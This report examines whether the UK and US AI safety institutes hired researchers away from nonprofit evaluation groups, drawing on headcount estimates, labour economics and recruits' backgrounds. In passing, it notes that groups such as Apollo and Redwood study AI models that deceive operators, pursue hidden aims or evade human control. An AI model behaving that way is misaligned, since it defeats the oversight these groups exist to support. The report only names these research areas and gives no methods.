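# Did government AI safety institutes draw staff away from nonprofit evaluation and research groups?

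## State AI safety institutes and the pool of people they could hire

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study the dangers those models may pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and other countries followed. The institutes needed people who knew how large AI models behave and how to test them for dangerous abilities. Only a few hundred people worldwide did technical AI safety research at the time, most of them at nonprofits, universities and AI companies. The institutes may have brought new people into this work, or may mainly have hired people already doing it.

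Losing a few staff disrupts a nonprofit far more than a ministry or a large company, because the nonprofits are small. In a group of thirty, three or four people may have written the test software, manage the contacts at each AI company and train new staff. If they all leave within a few months, a project can stop until others learn their work.

Researchers who leave a nonprofit for a government institute also come under the authority of a minister or president, which can change what the public gets to read even if their work stays much the same. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the American institute has stopped publishing its research and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

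### What the institutes do

Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, define these institutes by three tasks: evaluating AI systems, especially the most advanced; researching how to assess their risks; and sharing information among governments, companies and universities. Most institutes cannot issue rules or fines. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. An institute in that position has to be useful to the companies it tests, so the quality of its staff probably matters more than it would at a regulator that could compel companies to cooperate.

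A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how it behaves. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, testers might build a practice network with weaknesses in it, give the model a command line and a target, run the attempt many times and record how far it gets. Kore and Dhawan list four common kinds:

- automated capability assessments, which put a model through large sets of tasks and score the answers;
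- red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model produce harmful output or behave unsafely;
- human uplift evaluations, which measure how much better people do at a task, including a dangerous one, with the model's help;
- agent evaluations, which test systems that act with some autonomy, such as a model that plans and carries out a long job on a computer.

None of these certifies that a model is safe, and the British institute does not claim to do so. Kore and Dhawan also cite Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who argue that developers can game a test by training a model on the test material, and that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour enough to invalidate earlier results. An institute therefore needs permanent staff to keep writing new tests and repeating old ones.

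The case for having the state employ those people dates from the start of the British effort. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the institute's forerunner, argued that a neutral third party should develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". METR and other nonprofits were already third parties of that kind, but they lacked government backing, and the companies could choose how much to show them.

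### Names, dates and place in government

The British body began in April 2023 as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and soon became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. That day Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee by letter that its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). On 14 February 2025 it was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the change to a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and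 crime. The institute has remained inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

The American body was announced in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay at NIST. It was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, around the time of an order by President Trump to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the body's current name. Nearly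 all of its hiring took place under the two earlier names, so CAISI is the more useful name for that history.

The US agency's place in government has also become less settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. The agency has always been much smaller than its British counterpart. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

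Japan set up an institute early in 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain that now have something similar. The European Union instead placed an AI safety unit inside its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that carries out the AI Act, so the people who test models work beside the people who enforce the law.

### Who else employed these specialists

The question concerns only a few nonprofits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley group founded in 2021, does theoretical research on how to make an AI system's aims trustworthy. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, became a separate organisation in 2023 and was renamed METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and refuses money from AI companies, though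 it accepts free use of their models.

Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, tests whether models pursue hidden aims or deceive the people who run them. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, works on AI control: methods for getting useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to do harm. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines technical research with public advocacy.

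Of these groups, METR and Apollo do the work most similar to that of the institutes. AISI's listed research subjects include whether AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, copy themselves or evade human control, and METR studies very similar questions. Anyone who does this work well at one organisation is therefore a natural candidate for a job at the other. AISI's list also includes control, which is Redwood's speciality.

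University groups make up another part of the pool. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is among the oldest, and MIT, Stanford and Cambridge also have teams, most of them a professor with a handful of students and postdocs. The pool also includes the safety teams inside AI companies, mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These teams study their employers' models with access that outsiders seldom get. The companies also pay far more. Kore and Dhawan report that several institutes have struggled to attract and keep technical staff for that reason, and that some have tried joint appointments with universities, research sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships in response.

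### How large the pool was

The most detailed public count of people working on AI safety comes from Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) worked on technical AI safety research, and another 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 his estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. A curve fitted to his data on technical work rises by about 21% a year.

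He built the count from a list of organisations active in the field, about 70 technical and nearly 50 non-technical, which he compiled with web searches and an AI research tool. For each, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of people working on safety. The entries below are the most relevant to the institutes' hiring.

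| Organisation | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Non-technical FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 50 | 25 |
| CAISI | none listed | 10 |
| European AI Office | none listed | 50 |
| METR | 31 | none listed |
| Apollo Research | 19 | none listed |
| Redwood Research | 10 | none listed |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 5 |
| ARC | 4 | none listed |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | none listed |
| Anthropic | 40 | none listed |
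| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |

These numbers are rough, and most of the known errors make the field look too small. The count covers only people at organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety, so it misses university researchers who do such work under another label, company engineers who do it part of the time, and many Chinese groups. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where the table has 10, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. One critic noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for earlier years, and estimated that the true 2025 total might be 50% to 100% higher, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people. Other errors make the field look too large. A researcher at a Cambridge centre with 25 FTEs on the non-technical list thought that perhaps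 a quarter of them belonged there.

The growth rate is less certain than the totals. McAleese's 2025 model counts every organisation at its present size from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when the company was new. This inflates the early years and hides any growth inside existing groups, which lowers the estimated rate. However, part of the apparent doubling since 2022 comes from a wider search. His older model, run forward to 2025, predicted only 484 technical FTEs. The field clearly grew fast while the institutes were hiring, but the data are too weak to show whether it grew by 15% or 30% a year.

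By this count, AISI's 50 technical FTEs made up about 8% of the technical field, or about 4% if the field was twice as large as counted. Two years after its founding, AISI was the largest single entry on the technical list. Counting AISI's non-technical staff, the three state bodies (AISI, CAISI and the European AI Office) had about 135 of roughly 1,100 FTEs, or about an eighth.

AISI's share was far higher within evaluation, where McAleese lists only three organisations. AISI had 50 staff, as many as METR (31) and Apollo (19) combined. Hiring all 50 from those two groups would have emptied them. Neither was emptied, so most of AISI's staff must have come from elsewhere, and much of the argument depends on where.

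Total headcounts don't show whether AISI drew staff from other groups on the list. If AISI hired a machine-learning engineer from a bank, or an academic who had never described her work as AI safety, the total would grow because the tables had not counted that person before, and no other listed group would have lost anyone. If AISI instead hired a METR researcher and METR replaced them with a newcomer to the field, the totals would look the same.

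There are two views on this question. The crowding-out view is that the institutes hired from a pool of a few hundred specialists, so nonprofits lost much of the talent that governments gained, and the work lost its independence. The added-talent view is that the institutes enlarged the field by hiring people the nonprofits would never have employed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri represent this second view, crediting AISI with bringing leading technical people into government at salaries below those in the private sector.

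## What it means to draw staff away, and how to measure it

The crowding-out and added-talent views differ on how many people would work on AI safety today if governments had never set up the institutes. Nobody can observe this alternative history, which economists call the counterfactual. Estimating it requires knowing what each recruit would have done otherwise and what happened to the job the recruit left or turned down.

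### Four routes into an institute

Recruits reach an institute in one of four ways:

- a researcher resigns from a nonprofit and joins the institute;
- a candidate turns down a nonprofit's offer and takes the institute's;
- a researcher or engineer moves from a company or a university;
- someone who has never worked on AI safety enters the field by joining the institute.

Resignations are the easiest losses to count, because the person's career history shows both employers. A declined offer usually leaves no public trace. Suppose a nonprofit of thirty people makes five job offers in a year. Two candidates choose an institute instead, and one employee resigns to join it. Counting only resignations would give a loss of one. But the nonprofit ends the year with 32 people when it would have had 35, so it lost three. The loss is also harder to notice because the nonprofit still grew.

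The routes overlap, so a tally by previous employer misses more of the loss. The two candidates who declined the offers also came from somewhere, perhaps one from a bank and the other from a doctoral programme. The tally would count them as a move from a company and a new entrant, and would show no loss to any nonprofit.

Other moves neither harm the nonprofits nor add anyone to the field. If a member of Google DeepMind's safety team joins an institute and would otherwise have stayed at the company, AI safety has the same number of people as before unless the company hires a replacement from outside the field. The nonprofits' loss and the field's gain are therefore separate quantities.

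### A formula for the net addition

Let H be the number of people an institute hires, and r the share of them who would otherwise have worked on AI safety for another employer. Each hire of that kind is a relocation. Let b be the share of the resulting gaps that newcomers to the field fill (backfill). The net addition, meaning the number of extra people who work on AI safety because the institute hired, is then:

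H(1 − r(1 − b))

The institute's hiring opens Hr posts at other employers. Newcomers fill Hrb of them, and Hr(1 − b) stay empty. Subtracting the empty posts from the H people hired gives the formula.

Take ten hires, with r at 0.6 and b at 0.5. Six of the ten would have worked for another safety employer. Newcomers fill three of those six posts and the other three stay empty, so the field gains seven people. Other values give very different answers for the same ten hires:

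| Share who would have worked on AI safety anyway (r) | No backfill (b = 0) | Half backfilled (b = 0.5) | Nine in ten backfilled (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 7 | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Backfill matters most when relocation is common. At r = 0.9, the net addition is one person if nobody fills the gaps and about nine if newcomers fill most of them. So proof that nearly every recruit came from a safety group would not settle the question unless we also knew something about whom those groups hired next.

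Nonprofits can also be harmed even when the net addition is high, so supporters of either view could cite an accurate figure. If three of the six relocated recruits would have worked at nonprofits, and the rest at companies or universities, the same backfill rate leaves nonprofits one and a half posts short while the field gains seven people.

The value of b also depends on when one measures it. It is close to zero a month after a resignation. Two years later the group may have hired and trained a replacement, but it has still lost the work that the person who left would have done in the meantime.

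There is little general evidence on b. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once promoted the argument that a surgeon who saves 100 lives makes less difference than that, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives this argument less weight, partly because an employer who loses a skilled candidate often has no suitable substitute and leaves the role empty. If AI safety groups are in that position, b is well below one.

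Employers often try to replace people who leave. Mercan and Schoefer (2020) report in *Jobs and Matches* that employers classify 56% of vacancies as replacements for someone who quit. This is the share of vacancies that arise from quits. It is not a backfill rate, because it doesn't measure how many of those vacancies employers fill, or with whom.

### Vacancy chains

A nonprofit that loses a researcher may replace them with someone from another AI safety group. That leaves a vacancy at the second group, which may recruit from a third. Economists call this a vacancy chain. It ends when a newcomer takes a post or an employer gives up on filling one.

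For this reason b has to describe the end of the chain. Suppose every safety group in the chain that loses someone has a 40% chance of hiring a newcomer, a 20% chance of hiring from another safety group and a 40% chance of leaving the post empty. If p is the chance of hiring a newcomer and q the chance of hiring from another safety group, the chance that a newcomer eventually enters is p/(1 − q), which here is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, the value in the ten-hire example. Someone who checked only whether the original nonprofit had refilled its post would set b at 0.6 and put the net addition at 7.6 people instead of seven.

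The employer that ends up with the unfilled post may never have dealt with the institute. It will probably be one of the less attractive employers in the field, such as a new group with uncertain funding, because better-known groups can recruit people to fill their vacancies.

Vacancy chains also make hiring figures hard to interpret. The Philadelphia Fed's *The propagation of vacancy chains and their impact on labor market dynamics* introduces a model by Elsby, Gottfries, Michaels and Ratner of how quits set off replacement hiring. In most theories of the labour market, when some firms recruit heavily, others hire less, because more employers are competing for the same workers and recruiting costs rise. In this model, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement hiring means job vacancies beget more vacancies*, when firms strongly want to replace leavers, hiring instead leads to more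 hiring until rising costs stop it. If something similar happened in AI safety, nonprofits would have advertised more jobs and made more hires after the institutes opened, but much of that activity could have been the same few hundred people moving between employers.

### What economists have found about crowding out

Economists have studied much larger cases of crowding out, in which public hiring or spending reduces the same activity by others. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) examines what happens when a government pays for more research but the number of researchers cannot rise quickly. Most research spending goes on salaries. If the supply of scientists is inelastic, meaning higher pay attracts few extra people, much of the new money raises the pay of scientists who would have been working anyway.

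Goolsbee tested this with wages from the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey of employment. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP column about the paper, gives the period as 1968 to 1994. It adds that federal research spending raised pay for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, who worked on defence projects, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers. This difference makes a general boom in engineers' pay a less likely explanation for the result.

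Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. At 50%, a programme that appeared to yield 150 units of extra research would have produced 100. Employers without government money also suffer, because they have to match the higher wages. His example was a computer manufacturer that must pay more for electrical engineers when the government wants them too.

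Later studies support the idea that supply responds slowly. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) links US patents from 1970 to 2019 to their stock-market value. A 1% rise in the payoff to inventors in a field drew in only 0.14% more inventors over the whole period, and 0.07% from 1996 onwards. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) finds that some of the Dutch government's tax support for research between 1997 and 2004 went into pay. A 10% increase in the share of the wage that the scheme covered raised research wages by about 2%.

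Such elasticities give a rough estimate of displacement. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses the textbook model of supply and demand to estimate how many jobs appear when one more worker joins an occupation. The same model gives how many workers join when a government creates one more job. If the government is a small part of the market, that number is s/(s + d), where s is the elasticity of supply and d is the elasticity of other employers' demand, written as a positive number. With s at 0.14, and d set at 1 for illustration, 100 government posts add about 12 researchers to the field and draw about 88 from other employers. With s at 1 and the same d, they add 50 and draw 50.

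Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, reached the opposite conclusion to Goolsbee's. They studied 26 industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD over 23 years, along with a large sample of French firms. Research subsidies and private research can rise together for many reasons, so they used changes in defence budgets, which depend more on wars and elections than on an industry's prospects. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry. The preferred estimate for French firms was smaller, at 1.2%.

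Their data on jobs are less decisive. In simple correlations across the OECD, employment of research workers rose more than their pay, as one would expect if supply were elastic, but estimates based on defence budgets were too imprecise to confirm this. Moretti and colleagues also suggest that the extra workers may have come from other industries or countries, so much of the increase could be relocation.

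Economists have studied more directly whether government jobs replace other jobs. In *Public Employment and Labor Market Performances*, Algan, Cahuc and Zylberberg (2002) compared public and private employment in 17 OECD countries between 1960 and 2000. On average, 100 new public jobs may have eliminated about 150 private jobs and added about 33 people to the unemployed. More private jobs can be lost than public jobs created because attractive public jobs push up private wages and lead some people to stay unemployed while they wait for one. Algan and colleagues found a significant effect only in countries where the public sector produces close substitutes for private output and offers better pay or benefits.

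Other estimates are lower. Behar and Mok (2013), in *Does Public-Sector Employment Fully Crowd Out Private-Sector Employment?*, used data from many rich and developing countries and found roughly one private job lost for each public job. IZA World of Labor's *The effects of public sector employment on the economy*, a review of the research, describes a study of local areas in Britain that found no significant change in total private employment. Each additional public job came with about 0.5 more jobs in construction and services and 0.4 fewer in manufacturing. Comparisons between countries may overstate the losses, because governments may hire more when private jobs are already disappearing, so the figure of 150 is best read as the top of a wide range.

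### What carries over to a few hundred specialists

Goolsbee's premise fits the AI safety field well in the short run, because nobody could have trained a hundred experienced evaluators in the months after the Bletchley Park summit. It fits less well over three years, since the number of safety researchers grew quickly while the institutes were hiring. Goolsbee accepted that research subsidies can eventually draw more people into science.

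The part about wages applies less well here. The institutes have generally paid less than AI companies do, so they are unlikely to have raised pay across the field. Access to unreleased models, influence on ministers or the security of a large public budget could still have attracted people. A nonprofit that lost a candidate for one of those reasons would still have had an empty post, but there would have been no rise in wages to show it.

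Moretti and colleagues measured the effect of government money paid to private firms. Their findings are a better guide to the effects of an institute's grants than to those of its hiring, because hiring a researcher doesn't help any outside group pay for staff or equipment.

The 150-job figure does not apply here, since it depends on wages and unemployment across whole economies. The formula for net addition also cannot give a comparable result, because it never falls below zero when r and b are between zero and one. The field could lose more than ten people from ten hires only if the departures caused further losses, for instance by closing a project whose remaining staff then left AI safety. That could happen in a very small group, but it would be unusual.

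The conditions Algan and colleagues identified are more useful than their estimate. Those conditions suggest that METR and Apollo, whose work most resembles AISI's, were most at risk of losing staff. It is harder to judge whether the institutes offered better terms than those groups, and the answer may differ for junior engineers and team leaders.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to assume that a recruit would otherwise have stayed with their last employer. This can overstate the loss or hide it. If a METR researcher who had already decided to join an AI company goes to an institute instead, METR loses no more than it would have anyway. The last employer is an especially poor guide in the United States. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that the vast majority of the country's AI security talent works in companies, universities, federally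 funded research centres and nonprofits, or independently. Almost any specialist the US government hires will therefore have come from one of these backgrounds, whatever they would otherwise have done next.

The value of r also depends on who counts as an AI safety worker. The Institute for Law & AI says the leading companies have hundreds of researchers in alignment, safety and security, while McAleese counts 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Under the wider definition, more of the institutes' recruits from those companies would count as relocations, and the net addition would be smaller.

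Headcounts can also mislead about the quality of the work. If a nonprofit replaces the engineer who designed its tests with a recent graduate, the formula shows no loss. It can miss gains too. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals*, an essay about charity recruitment, defines the value of a hire as the good a person does in the new job minus the good they would have done elsewhere. By that measure, a researcher's move into government is worthwhile if they do more good there, even though the field is no larger.

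Finally, a nonprofit may be short of staff for reasons unrelated to the institutes. AI companies may have outbid it, or a donor may have withdrawn. Some groups also reject most applicants. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on ...*, a post about charities in the effective altruism (EA) movement, notes that a group can be held back by a lack of staff and still set a very high bar for hiring. Some of these charities hold unconventional views and turn away candidates who look suitable on paper but do not share those views. Such a group might have been just as short of staff without the institutes.

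### The state of direct research

No study appears to have measured how the AI safety institutes affected staffing at other organisations. The closest work, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most took 73% of workers moving out of AI jobs in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. That suggests nonprofits were recruiting in a market where a few large employers already hired much of the talent. But the data stop before the first institutes opened and exclude moves between regions, so a researcher who went from Berkeley to London would not appear. Newer records of the same kind would show where people had worked, but still not which job offers they had declined.

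*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examines whether IT consulting firms could provide engineers for AI safety work. It uses LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many machine-learning research staff the firms have, and tests their abilities in a work trial lasting several days. A large pool of potential replacements would make a high b possible, provided that nonprofits were willing to hire from it.

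The institutes could produce much better evidence from their own recruitment files. They could ask each recruit which other offers they had, then find out where applicants who narrowly missed a job went to work. Those applicants are probably similar to those hired, so their next jobs are a reasonable guide to what the recruits would have done otherwise. Nonprofits could report how many candidates they lost to an institute, how long each post stayed open, and where the person who filled it had worked before.

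## Where the UK institute's researchers came from

AISI had more staff than any other government body in McAleese's count, so if many people left the nonprofits for government, the moves should be easiest to find there. AISI does not appear to have published a breakdown of its staff by previous employer, so the evidence comes from progress reports in its first year, later statements and press coverage, and a civil service register that names some of its best-paid recruits.

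### From one researcher to more than a hundred

In April 2023 Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his doctorate to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June to chair the new taskforce, Rajkumar, who had three years' experience, was the only researcher on frontier AI (the most advanced models) in a department of about 1,500 civil servants.

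Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce published that total in its first two reports, and headcounts appeared in the next two. A ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, also puts the number of researchers at 14. The answer is undated, but it refers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name the government used only from 7 September to 2 November 2023.

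| Date | Researchers or technical staff | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 September 2023 | not given | over 50 |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | not given |
| 30 October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| November 2026 | over 100 | not given |

Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that AISI had taken on 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, a short web summary of the same document, instead describes them as 23 new researchers since October. Hogarth's version is much more likely to be right, because combined experience rose by only 18 years over roughly the same months, and 23 new specialists would have added far more.

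The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported a team of more than 30 in May 2024, but official figures are sparse after that. McAleese put the technical staff at 50 in September 2025. By the summer of 2026, the institute's advert for a new head, *Director AISI*, referred to over 100 technical staff, as its website still does. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in total. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total is probably well above 100, but it gives no exact number.

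No official turnover figure seems to exist either. Retention is clearly a concern, because the AI Security Institute has advertised for a specialist to work on it. The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describes "a labour market that looks very different from most of the Civil Service".

Because of turnover, AISI must have hired more people since 2023 than work there now. Many of its contracts last two years. If it kept 100 technical posts filled and everyone in them left after two years, it would have to recruit 50 people a year. Nonprofits and other employers would then have lost more people to AISI than its headcount suggests, although they could also have hired some of those who left.

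### The trouble with counting years of experience

Hogarth called the total years of frontier AI experience AISI's "core KPI", or main measure of performance. The total measures how much expertise the government had gathered but not whether anyone else lost it, because five years at Redwood Research count the same as five years at Microsoft or in a university laboratory.

In February 2024 the total worked out to an average of 7.3 years' experience for each of the 23 researchers, so as a group these first recruits were not new to AI. They could still have been new to AI safety. An engineer who had spent seven years making language models faster, for example, would add seven years to the total despite being new to safety. A few professors with long careers could also have raised the average.

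Hiring a software engineer from a bank, with no background in frontier AI, would not at first have raised the total Hogarth measured, although such hires most clearly add talent to the field. An institute trying to maximise that total would therefore have favoured established specialists, whom other AI safety employers also wanted.

The measure also rises when nobody joins, because existing staff gain experience over time. A team of 23 gains nearly six years of experience in three months, which could account for up to a third of the increase between November and January. The measure combines arrivals and departures in one number, so the total might change little if a nonprofit researcher joined in the same month that a professor left. Hogarth did not say whether a part-time professor's experience counted in full. The fourth progress report gave no figure for years of experience.

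### What the official reports disclose about origins

The first progress report, from September 2023, contains the best official evidence that AISI hired people with nonprofit backgrounds. It lists five organisations where members of the research team had gained experience: two companies (Microsoft and DeepMind), two nonprofits (the Center for AI Safety and Redwood) and a university group (the Center for Human-Compatible AI). McAleese counted about ten people at each nonprofit two years later, so even a single departure would have mattered to either of them.

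However, someone with "experience" at Redwood could have resigned to join the taskforce, left a year earlier, or spent a summer there as an intern. The report gives neither names nor numbers. If three different people had worked at the three safety groups, and all of them were on the team when the minister counted 14 researchers, they would have made up about a fifth of the team. The true share could be higher if several people came from one group, or lower if one person had worked at two.

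In October the Frontier AI Taskforce announced two more senior recruits. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI systems. Hogarth wrote that persuading leading AI researchers to join the government had been his hardest challenge, because he could not match company pay and had to rely on the taskforce's mission. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he also reported that AI researchers had been urging people in their networks to join. Recruitment through personal networks tends to reach people already in a field, and METR, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety are all based in the Bay Area.

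By February 2024 Hogarth was emphasising recruits from companies. He praised the people who had "chosen to leave industry", and gave Leung as his example. He also announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, would become a research director. But the backgrounds of two leaders are a poor guide to those of the other 20 or so researchers.

Later descriptions of the staff are broader and give no proportions. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff came from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs. The New York Times lists British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but not nonprofits. It adds that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". This fits the view that much of the institute's staff came from companies, but some of these people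 could have been nonprofit researchers who turned down large offers from AI companies.

### Hiring from outside the civil service

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, can allow exceptions, and AISI has used many of them. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI told the regulator in 2024 that it wanted to hire people who were used to starting work about a week after they applied. DSIT argued that it could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

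The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people to agreed types of job without asking permission each time, as long as it gave candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and reported whom it had hired. The Commission later raised the limit and extended the method to other organisations. DSIT's *Response* to a freedom of information request about appointments since July 2024 confirms that many of its recent exceptions were short-term technical staff for AISI.

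These records suggest that AISI did not build its technical team mainly by moving civil servants from other departments. They do not show whether recruits came from nonprofits such as METR or companies such as Google. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the Commission's account as evidence that AISI has brought top technical people into government. The account supports that claim but does not cover whether those people already worked on AI safety.

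DSIT's *UX Engineer* (2024), a job advert from August 2024, offered a salary of £85,000 to £115,000 to a designer of software interfaces. About half of that was an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The job would last 12 to 24 months, as a fixed-term appointment, a loan or a secondment. By 2026, according to The New York Times, staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000.

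Such salaries would mean a large pay cut for a senior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, but a large rise for most British postdocs. On pay alone, AISI should have found it easier to recruit from universities than from AI companies. A nonprofit researcher in London or Berkeley could have seen their pay fall or rise substantially, depending on the group.

### The recruits whose backgrounds are public

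Official announcements, AISI's website and The New York Times together give previous positions for 11 people who did research for AISI or advised on it.

| Name | Joined, or first named | Previous position | Role in government | Kept the old post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | April 2023 | Doctoral student | AI policy adviser to the technology secretary | Paused doctorate |
| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | Associate professor, Oxford | Research director | Yes |
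| David Krueger | September 2023 | Assistant professor, Cambridge | Helped plan the research programme | Returned to academia after six months |
| Divya Siddarth | September 2023 | Co-founder, Collective Intelligence Project | Social evaluations | Yes, on secondment |
| Saffron Huang | September 2023 | Co-founder, Collective Intelligence Project | Social evaluations | Yes, on secondment |
| Jade Leung | October 2023 | Governance lead, OpenAI | Chief technology officer, later vice-chair | No |
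| Rumman Chowdhury | October 2023 | Chief executive, Humane Intelligence | Research director | Apparently yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Safety team leader, Google DeepMind | Research director | No |
| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | Professor, Oxford | Research director | Yes |
| Xander Davies | By May 2026 | Student, Harvard | Red-team leader | No post to keep |
| Pawan Mudigonda | By November 2026 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Research director | No |

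Five of the 11 came from universities (45%), three from nonprofits (27%) and three from companies (27%). Only Rajkumar, Leung, Irving, Davies and Mudigonda neither kept another post nor soon went back to one. Of these five, three came from companies, two were students, and none came from a nonprofit.

The three nonprofit recruits also came from groups that are not central to the dispute. The Collective Intelligence Project develops ways for the public to influence how technology is governed, and Humane Intelligence is best known for large public red-teaming events. No one in the table came directly from METR, Apollo, Redwood, ARC or the Center for AI Safety. But the first progress report shows that some people with experience at Redwood and the Center for AI Safety did join, so the table must be missing at least one relevant recruit.

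The recruits from companies also had different backgrounds. Irving and Leung already worked on AI safety or governance, so their moves to AISI did not add anyone to the field. Mudigonda worked on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to discover algorithms. That project is not mainly safety research, so if it was typical of his earlier work, his move added a person to the field. Irving has since left AISI. Leung became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

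The people who have run AISI came mostly from government. Ollie Ilott, its first director, had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Adam Beaumont, interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The present director, Henry de Zoete, was the Prime Minister's AI adviser and had earlier founded and invested in technology companies. None of the three left an AI safety group to take the job. Including them brings the count to 14 people, of whom three (21%) came from nonprofits and three from government.

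Applying any of these percentages to the whole institute would be a mistake. If 27% of 100 technical staff had come from nonprofits, those 27 people would have nearly equalled METR's entire technical staff in 2025. A loss of that size from one or two groups would have been easy to notice, but it could have gone unnoticed if the recruits came from many small organisations or if some had left their nonprofits long before they joined AISI.

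### Professors and founders on loan

Part-time staff and secondees need to be counted separately because they keep another job. Gal remained an associate professor at Oxford while he was a research director at AISI, and Summerfield still leads an Oxford laboratory. Counting either as a full recruit would overstate both AISI's gain and the university's loss. A professor who spent two days a week at AISI, for example, would count as 0.4 FTE. The hours that Gal and Summerfield worked there are not public.

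Krueger helped the taskforce plan its research before the Bletchley Park summit and then returned to academia and advocacy. Even if he worked for the government full time, Cambridge lost at most half a year of his work. Chowdhury's role lasted only from October to early February, when she and AISI agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so she could concentrate on her other projects.

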